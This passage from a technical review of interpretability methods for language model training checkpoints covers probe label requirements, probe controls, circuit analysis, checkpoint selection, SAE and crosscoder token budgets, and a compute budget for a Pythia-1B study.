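Whether 2,000 labels are enough depends on the task. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 finished models with between 32 and a million labels. They measured error as the chance that the probe ranks a random negative example above a random positive one, so guessing scores 0.5. For one kind of probe, which reads every layer, the error on true and false statements roughly followed this formula:

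- error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × B / (B + D√N)

Here D is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and B is a fitted constant, 3,400 for the Qwen2.5 models. The floor is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the floor is about 0.10, but the formula gives an error of 0.26 with 2,000 labels. Wu and Wei deliberately made their tasks hard by writing pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. On some public datasets, a probe came close to its best score with 32 labels.

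Probes needed fewer labels on larger models. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, a probe needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, while on the largest it needed 240. If early checkpoints also need more labels, as smaller models do, using the same 2,000 labels throughout training will make the early checkpoints look worse than they are. Doubling the labels at a few early checkpoints would show whether this is happening.

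### Subject number in Pythia-6.9B

He et al., who fitted a dictionary to Pythia's output matrix, also used probes to test whether activations contain information that the model's answers don't yet reflect. They built 320 prompts by combining 20 nouns, each in singular and plural form, with eight phrases, as in "The keys to the cabinet". At each of 32 checkpoints, they used a probe to predict from the final activation at the last token whether the subject was plural. They counted the model's own answer as correct if the model scored the right verb (here "are") above the wrong one ("is").

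Each probe was tested only on nouns that were not in its training data. This precaution is essential because a probe on Pythia-6.9B has 4,097 parameters and was trained on only about 256 prompts, so it can fit almost any set of training labels perfectly.

By step 512, the probe was nearly perfect, while the model's answers were still no better than chance. The next table comes from a broader set of tasks at 24 checkpoints, for which He and colleagues used a slightly different linear probe.

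| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model's answers, step 512 | Model's answers, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet are" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| 6.9B, similar, with more varied nouns and verbs | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators likes" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% |
| 6.9B, "Katherine can't help herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% |

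On the last task, the probe and the answers improved together, so the gap doesn't always appear. Where it does, its length is uncertain. In the first two rows, the model's answers had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint EleutherAI saved, so the activations could have been ahead by a handful of steps or by several hundred.

A small example shows how a probe can be more accurate than the model. Suppose the final activation is (1, 0.2) after a plural subject and (−1, 0.2) after a singular one. The model's preference for "are" over "is" is the dot product of that activation with the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix. If the difference is (0, 1), the result is 0.2 in both cases, so the model always answers "are" and is right half the time. A probe that reads the first number is always right. If training then moves the difference to (0.5, 1), the results become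 0.7 and −0.3, and the model answers correctly although its activations haven't changed.

### What a high score can come from

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. He and colleagues ran four controls on their probes:

| Control | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the untrained model | Whether the label is readable before any training | 43% to 60% in the table above, but up to 93% on other tasks |
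| Shuffled labels | Whether the probe can score well on meaningless labels | Below 56% on the agreement, name and number tasks |
| Prompt tokens only | Whether the words alone give the label away | Near chance for subject number |
| Random numbers instead of activations | Whether the classifier can fit unrelated inputs | Near chance for subject number |

Comparing against the untrained model changes conclusions more often than any other control. On questions like "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", probes scored 86% to 89% at step 0. By the end of training they were almost perfect, while Pythia-6.9B itself answered correctly between 45% and 63% of the time. He et al. reject the interpretation that the model has knowledge it fails to express, because individual numbers appeared in both the training and test prompts, and a probe could have learned a rough value for each number from its token. On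 a task about which of two people receives an object, the step-0 probe scored 93%.

A linear probe can score well above chance at step 0 because even random weights give different prompts different activations, as with the SAE features found at that step. Any later gain should therefore count from the step-0 score.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found the same thing in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They gave the model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and trained a probe on 288 examples to identify that sentence. At step 0, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels.

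A single word can also be enough to predict a label. Reblitz-Richardson probed the OLMo 2 checkpoints with pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words, or in word order, and recorded when the average accuracy across layers first reached 70%. The baseline was a classifier that used only the words, without any language model.

| Property | Example | Words-only classifier | Step at which the probe reached 70% |
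|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative word | "excellent" / "terrible" | 80% | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning from context | lying "to protect" / "to humiliate" | 63% | 5,000 |
| Grammaticality | "handed the finished report" / "handed finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 |

The dates follow the same order as the baselines, so the dates may reflect how easily each concept can be identified from words alone more than when the model acquired it. Reblitz-Richardson makes this point and relies on a stricter test for moral meaning. At the final checkpoint, a probe trained on three types of sentence reached 85% on a fourth type that shared almost none of the words that decide the label, compared with 60% for the words-only classifier. At step 0, accuracy on the same test was at chance.

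The dates are also noisy. Of four random splits of the sentences about moral context, two gave step 4,000 and two gave step 7,000 for the same property in the same model.

Once a property becomes easy to read, a probe has little left to measure. Probe accuracy for morally loaded words reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there to step 36,000, where the series ends. Reblitz-Richardson tried to detect later changes by adding noise to the activations until the probe failed. The noise the probe could withstand fell from 18.3 to 4.7 after step 4,000, but most of that drop came from the size of the activations. After rescaling, the figure was nearly flat, at 13.8 and 15.0.

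### Readable but unused

A good probe score, with every control in place, shows that the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it. In the test by Rubin and colleagues, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time after 8.4 billion training tokens, while the model's own answers were at chance. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model's answers scored 89.6%. The model's score depends heavily on the setting, and fell to 37.7% when they added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0. They chose the main setting after seeing results from many, and they don't claim that the model answers by using what the probe reads.

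Such a gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses the information on the way to its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose the right answer is A or B, and the model always scores A at 0. It scores B at −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right, so it always answers A. A probe on the activations could be right every time the model is wrong, but so could a classifier that reads only the two scores. The scores still contain the information, but they are badly calibrated for choosing the answer with the larger score.

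Their experiments used prompts that pair several names with tasks and then ask for the task of one name. The baseline for a probe should be higher than the 4% expected from guessing among all 25 possible tasks, because a probe that only detects which six tasks are in the prompt can reach 17%. On 193 wrong answers at the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, they detected no difference between classifiers trained on the final activation and classifiers trained on the scores.

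To test whether the model responds to what a probe reads, they added a vector to the activations when the model was wrong. The vector pointed from the model's answer towards the correct answer or the probe's choice, or in a random direction. The table shows how many wrong answers each type of vector corrected in Pythia-1.4B.

| Step | Wrong answers | Correct direction | Probe's direction | Random direction |
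|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 1,000, even the correct direction had almost no effect. By step 8,000 the correct direction usually worked, but the probe's direction rarely did, probably because the probe often chose the wrong task. This test gives better evidence than accuracy alone and takes only one more partial run of the model per prompt. The evidence is still limited because Ravulapalli and Chadha used different layers at different checkpoints, and because a model can respond to an artificial push along a direction that it doesn't normally use.

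### One probe per feature

Linear probes take little compute only when you need few of them. Ge and colleagues used probes to check their crosscoder's decoder norms, which required one probe per feature at each checkpoint. For 6,144 features and 32 checkpoints, that came to 196,608 probes, each trained on 100 million tokens.

If all the probes at a checkpoint share the same tokens, the work takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the compute for the crosscoder. Nearly all of that goes to harvesting activations. If every feature needed its own tokens, harvesting would take about 22 times the compute used to pretrain Pythia-160M, so sharing tokens is the only practical design.

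Fitting many probes takes substantial compute even when they share harvested activations. A set of F probes has as many weights as the encoder of an SAE with F features. For the 98,304-feature crosscoder, fitting the probes would take nearly as much compute as harvesting, and the total would grow with the number of features times the number of checkpoints. The probes would also still need labels from a dictionary, as they did in Ge and colleagues' work.

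Probing each part of a model separately also multiplies the number of probes. *Output Dilution* (2026) describes probes for the individual experts in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The study uses 240 sentence pairs, as little text as other probe studies, but covers only 11 of the 244 published checkpoints.

Each linear probe tests only for its own label, no matter how many a researcher fits. A researcher without a list of candidates still needs a dictionary to find out what emerged near step 1,000.

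### Circuits across checkpoints

Circuit analysis also starts from a chosen task, but it looks for a circuit, the small set of components, such as attention heads, that together produce the answer. Heads keep their positions throughout training, so a researcher can compare the same head at every checkpoint without having to match heads between checkpoints, although a head's role may move to another head.

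The usual test compares two prompts that need different answers, such as "The teachers near the desk" and "The teacher near the desk". The researcher replaces one component's output on the first prompt with its output on the second and measures the change in the answer. Testing each of the 1,024 attention heads in Pythia-6.9B this way, with 1,000 pairs of 20-token prompts, would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per checkpoint. Testing all 154 checkpoints would take about 3.5 times the compute for one SAE at one checkpoint.

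A gradient gives an estimate for all components together. Ge and colleagues used this approach for the features of their crosscoder:

- effect of a feature ≈ (its activity on prompt 1 − its activity on prompt 2) × (change in the answer per unit of activity)

The last factor is the gradient. For attention heads, the method needs a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as three forward passes for each pair. The total for the same 154 checkpoints falls to about 1% of the compute for one SAE. The method's estimate assumes that the answer changes in proportion to the activity. This is often untrue for large changes, so Ge and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues both used gradients at several points.

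Tigges, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits across training and model sizes and concluded that circuit analyses are consistent across both (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). If circuits are that stable, a careful analysis at one late checkpoint can guide much quicker checks at the others.

He and colleagues caution that such studies may date an attention head's function too late. Some of the scores used to identify that function are computed using the output matrix, which changes quickly early in training. A head that seems to begin performing its function at step 1,000 may have been supplying the right information earlier, before the output matrix could turn it into the right word.

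## Which checkpoints, layers and tokens can be left out?

Researchers who need dictionaries can still leave out much of the training run. In the compute formula, the total is proportional to both the number of checkpoints and the number of tokens, so halving either one halves the total. Cutting layers or features reduces only the compute for dictionaries, which is most of the total for the widest dictionary on Pythia-160M but only about a tenth for a single layer of Pythia-6.9B.

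### Three schedules for Pythia

Ge and colleagues kept all 20 checkpoints saved before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of training. Xu and colleagues also kept every early checkpoint for their warm-started series, but from step 23,000 they used only one every 5,000 steps. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit and colleagues picked four checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000), and trained each crosscoder on two or three of them.

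| | Ge and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Bayazit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 32 | 57 | 4 |
| Before step 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| From step 10,000 to 100,000 | 8 | 29 | 0 |
| Longest gap, in steps | 14,000 | 5,000 | 141,000 |

All three schedules favour the start of training, which makes sense because features form and die much faster then, but they risk missing changes later. Ge and colleagues found that induction features in Pythia-6.9B mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000, where their schedule includes only 8 of the 91 saved checkpoints. A feature that formed just after step 47,000 would first show up at step 61,000, about 29 billion tokens later. A feature that lasted only 5,000 steps in that part of training would have a 36% chance of being present at a scheduled checkpoint.

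Skipping checkpoints can make a feature seem to form later than it did. If the feature forms once and then persists, a researcher can narrow down the date by testing the checkpoint in the middle of the gap, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Four extra checkpoints are enough to narrow a 14,000-step gap to 1,000 steps. This doesn't help with features that form and disappear within a gap, because the checkpoints on either side show no change.

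Leaving out checkpoints also changes what a shared dictionary learns. When He and colleagues refitted their Pythia-1B dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, the new dictionary had almost no features that are strong early and then decay. When they kept the original dictionary and only ignored those checkpoints, the share of such features was still 25%, so the new dictionary had failed to learn them.

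For some models, the available checkpoints are so far apart that researchers have little choice. He et al. rejected Olmo 3 for their study because its first stage has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000. The first intermediate checkpoint of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, comes after 10 billion tokens. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, has checkpoints about 94 billion tokens apart, a gap nearly a third as long as Pythia's whole run.

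### Scanning for changes before fitting anything

Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints with two quick measurements. They tested every checkpoint on subject-verb agreement and computed the cosine similarity between the middle-layer activations of every pair of checkpoints on the same sentences. In Pythia-1B, agreement accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, and the activations also changed sharply in that period. A smaller bend in the accuracy curve at 1 billion tokens suggested that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before agreement across a distracting clause.

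Accuracy can level off while activations are still changing. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Someone choosing checkpoints by accuracy alone would have had no reason to study the ones in between.

Accuracy and loss can also show a change later than it happens in the activations, because both depend on the output matrix. He and colleagues took Pythia-1B's final-layer activations at step 256 and scored them with the output matrix from step 1,000 instead of its own. The prediction loss fell by 1.50 nats, so the activations already supported much better predictions than the model was making.

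Scanning the output matrix requires no text. He and colleagues found the ten main directions of variation among the matrix's rows at each checkpoint and measured how far the space spanned by those directions moved between consecutive checkpoints. The movement was largest in the interval ending at step 256 for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, and at step 512 for Pythia-6.9B. They also trained classifiers to recognise 35 categories of word, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of Pythia-160M's output matrix. The median accuracy rose from 50% at step 0 to 87% at the end, and 33 of the 35 categories had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000.

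Scans like these can produce false peaks in at least two ways:

- **Uneven spacing.** Pythia's checkpoints are 1 step apart at first and 1,000 steps apart later, so neighbouring checkpoints differ more where the gaps are wider. He and colleagues convert changes in their dictionaries into rates per unit of log step before looking for a peak.
- **A shared offset.** If all the vectors at a checkpoint contain the same large component, their cosine similarities will be high whatever else changes. He and colleagues found such an offset in the output matrices and subtracted the average row. The same precaution makes sense for activations.

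Choosing checkpoints by scan works well for questions about a known ability, such as agreement. It is riskier for open-ended exploration, because a feature can form without changing either the task score or the average similarity. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may depend on which checkpoints they chose. The denser schedules of Ge and colleagues or Xu and colleagues are safer for exploration.

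### Can researchers fill in the skipped checkpoints?

If a model changes smoothly, a researcher can estimate its state at a skipped checkpoint from the two on either side. To test this, He and colleagues used eight of the 122 Pythia checkpoints they had left out of their crosscoders, from step 10,000 to step 123,000. A crosscoder has no encoder or decoder for a checkpoint it wasn't trained on, so they averaged those of the two nearest fitted checkpoints, weighted by closeness in log step. For step 10,000, this gives about 76% of the weight to step 9,000 and 24% to step 14,000.

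An 8,192-feature dictionary was trained on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. At all eight held-out checkpoints, its explained variance was within 0.011 of the level at the training checkpoints, so it had not just memorised those 32.

The result is stronger evidence about the output matrix than about the dictionary, because averaging the neighbouring matrices directly, with no dictionary, gave an even better reconstruction. He and colleagues also calculated each token's code mostly from that token's rows at the 32 fitted checkpoints, so the test used a lot of information from nearby steps. The simplest explanation is that the output matrix changes smoothly after step 10,000.

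In Pythia-1B, interpolation failed at two of the eight checkpoints, steps 113,000 and 123,000. The reconstruction was again within 0.01 at the other six. Both failures are next to step 116,000, where the saved output matrix is unusual and even the fitted dictionary's explained variance drops to 0.755. About 80% of the estimate for step 113,000 comes from that checkpoint, and averaging the matrices directly explained only 36% of the variance at step 113,000. With a sparse schedule, one unusual checkpoint can spoil the estimates on both sides of it. A scan of all the checkpoints would probably flag it in advance.

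The test starts at step 10,000, so it doesn't support skipping checkpoints around step 1,000, where the model changes fastest. It also doesn't cover activations. A researcher with an activation crosscoder could run the same test by collecting activations on a few hundred thousand tokens at a skipped checkpoint, but the average reconstruction could be good even if the crosscoder missed a few short-lived features.

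### What fewer tokens do to a dictionary

Ghosh and colleagues compared small token budgets with a budget of 500 million tokens, using four SAE designs and three models: Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B.

Reconstruction quality stopped improving early in SAE training. It was measured as the share of the model's predictive ability that remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, with 0 set at the result of replacing the activation with zeros. For the BatchTopK design on Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on 500 million tokens scored 0.007 higher than those trained on 5 million and 0.002 higher than those trained on 25 million. Language models could describe features from the 50-million-token SAEs about as well as features from the 500-million-token ones. For the ReLU design, more training data worsened feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs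 because a more specific one activates instead.

The features themselves took much longer to settle. The earlier figures for Gemma 2 2B showed that most features had no close match at 50 million tokens, and the other two models did worse:

| Training tokens | Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | Pythia-160M, ReLU | Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | Qwen3-8B, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1.7% | 23.5% | 1.1% | 18.6% |
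| 25 million | 8.4% | 29.1% | 8.8% | 25.2% |
| 50 million | 14.9% | 32.2% | 18.2% | 29.5% |

The table gives the share of features that closely match one in the 500-million-token SAE. The shares were still rising at 50 million tokens, so these results don't show that any feature can never be reproduced. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge as the data grows, provided that there is a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its features, and that training finds it. If several dictionaries fit equally well, as Gerasimov and colleagues suspect for some groups of features, more data won't determine which one training finds.

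Training a dictionary on 50 million tokens instead of 800 million cuts the compute by a factor of 16. The smaller number is probably acceptable for following explained variance or the general mix of features across checkpoints, but it is a poor choice for matching features between separately trained dictionaries. A crosscoder avoids the matching, but a second crosscoder trained on so few tokens might contain quite different features.

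Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how much compute the smaller budgets save. Their pipeline runs the model on the full stream of text and then discards up to 99% of the activations, so collecting activations takes as much compute as it would if they kept them all. They also say they kept the number of training steps fixed, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that training uses each activation once. To save compute, a researcher would have to run the model on less text.

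Choosing activations carefully didn't make up for having fewer of them. Ghosh and colleagues picked activations that were as far apart as possible instead of sampling at random. The resulting features were easier for language models to describe in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. The selected activations were 12% to 34% longer than average, so the SAE trained on an unusual sample. The method would also choose different tokens at each checkpoint, but a crosscoder needs the same tokens at all of them.

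None of these experiments used a series of checkpoints. Early checkpoints might need fewer tokens because the model is simpler, or more tokens because its activations are harder to separate.

### Which layers to leave out

Most checkpoint studies use one middle layer. Bayazit and colleagues cite earlier findings to justify this: middle layers hold more abstract information about language, while the first and last layers are more involved in processing the input and producing the output.

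Ge and colleagues checked their choice of layer 6 by training a 24,576-feature crosscoder on each of Pythia-160M's twelve layers. Most middle layers showed the same patterns of feature formation as layer 6, but in layers 0 and 1 most features were present from the start. One middle layer is therefore a reasonable guide to the general pattern in the others. These results come from plots of 50 random features per layer in one small model, so they are weak evidence about whether a particular feature forms at the same time in every layer.

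A multi-layer SAE is one dictionary trained on activations from every layer. It has only one set of features to store and label, but it needs as much compute as separate SAEs if it processes every layer's activation for each token. Sampling one layer per token would lower the compute for twelve layers of Pythia-160M at 32 checkpoints, with 24,576 features, from 7.8 × 10¹⁹ to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the SAE would see only a twelfth as many tokens from each layer.

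The multi-layer sparse autoencoder (SAE) design assumes that a feature has the same direction in every layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design and found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that this layer varied from token to token. A researcher using a multi-layer SAE across checkpoints would have to distinguish a feature that formed later in training from one that moved to a different layer.

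A compromise is to train one SAE for each group of similar neighbouring layers. In *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*, Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024) report that this made training up to six times faster on Pythia-160M without harming reconstruction. But layers that are similar at the end of training may not be similar at step 500, so the groups would need checking at several checkpoints.

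### Cheaper dictionaries

A Switch SAE divides its dictionary of features among many small SAEs, called experts. A small router sends each activation to one expert, so only that expert runs. With 32 experts, this cuts the dictionary's compute by a factor of about 32 without changing the number of weights.

Harvesting would still take the same compute, so this would cut the total for the 98,304-feature dictionary on Pythia-160M by a factor of about 3.5. It would save only about 10% for the 32,768-feature dictionary on Pythia-6.9B.

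*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) found that Switch SAEs reconstructed activations better than other designs given the same training compute. However, tokens sent to different experts may need the same feature, so several experts can each learn a copy of it. A Switch SAE therefore does somewhat worse than an ordinary SAE with the same number of features.

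Duplicate features in different experts would complicate a checkpoint study. If every checkpoint had its own Switch SAE, a feature could seem to vanish because the router had started sending its tokens to another expert. A crosscoder with one routing decision per token for all checkpoints would avoid this, but Mudide et al., Lawson et al. and Ghilardi et al. worked only with finished models.

Lower numerical precision reduces memory and speeds up the arithmetic without changing the FLOP count. The 32-checkpoint crosscoder for Pythia-6.9B needs 137 GB. Storing everything at 16 bits would halve that, so the crosscoder would fit on one 80 GB GPU.

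Training dictionaries in 16-bit precision can lose small updates to rounding. He et al. started their 32,768-feature dictionaries with decoder entries between about −0.0055 and 0.0055, and used a learning rate of 0.00001, which is roughly how far the Adam optimiser moves a weight in one step. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 0.005 are about 0.00003 apart, so an update of 0.00001 would be rounded away. More than a quarter of the entries would not change at first for this reason. The usual solution is to keep the weights at 32 bits and do only the multiplications at 16, which gives up part of the memory saving.

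He et al. trained all their dictionaries at 32 bits. Ghosh et al. harvested activations from the two larger models in bfloat16, but did not test the effect. Lower precision is safer to try first in harvesting than in training, since harvesting has no small updates that rounding could erase.

### A budget for one question

Suppose a researcher wants to know when the middle layer of Pythia-1B forms the features it uses for subject-verb agreement. The study has four stages: a scan of all 154 checkpoints, a crosscoder trained on eight of them, a second crosscoder to check the first, and linear probes at all 154 checkpoints.

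At each checkpoint, the scan uses a million tokens of ordinary text and 2,000 agreement prompts of 20 tokens each. It records the loss, the accuracy, and the middle-layer activations of 10,000 tokens, which take up about 6 GB in total. The scan takes less than an hour at 100 trillion FLOP per second. Downloading the weights takes about 40 minutes at one gigabit per second.

If accuracy rises between steps 64 and 2,000, as Bayazit and colleagues found, the researcher could choose steps 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 50,000 and 143,000. The last two show which features persist late in training. Like theirs, the crosscoder has 16,384 features and trains on 400 million tokens. A second crosscoder, with a different random seed, trains on the same activations while they are being collected, to show which features are reproducible.

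The remaining 146 checkpoints are still useful for finding when features emerge. For the few features that turn out to affect agreement, the researcher can use the crosscoder to label whether each feature is active on each of a million tokens, and then train a linear probe for each feature at every checkpoint.

| Stage | Checkpoints | Tokens per checkpoint | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 154 | 1.04 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |
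| First crosscoder, including harvesting | 8 | 400 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Second crosscoder, same activations | 8 | 400 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Probes for the chosen features | 154 | 1 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total | | | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The total is about 0.35% of the compute used to pretrain Pythia-1B. Training a separate SAE of the same size at each of the 154 checkpoints would take 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 14 times that total, and all the features would still have to be matched across checkpoints.

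The two crosscoders need about 17 GB of memory, and eight copies of the model's first half need another 8 GB, so everything fits on one A100 without storing the training activations on disk. The whole study would take about 17 hours at 100 trillion FLOP per second. It could be slower in practice, since one crosscoder over eight checkpoints would take about 42 hours if each extra checkpoint added six hours, as in the timings Bayazit and colleagues report.

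Each extra checkpoint in the crosscoders adds about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 11% of the total. An extra checkpoint is worth adding if the probes indicate that a feature starts between two of the chosen steps. If an agreement feature appears in only one of the two crosscoders, a third seed or a larger token budget would be a better use of the compute.
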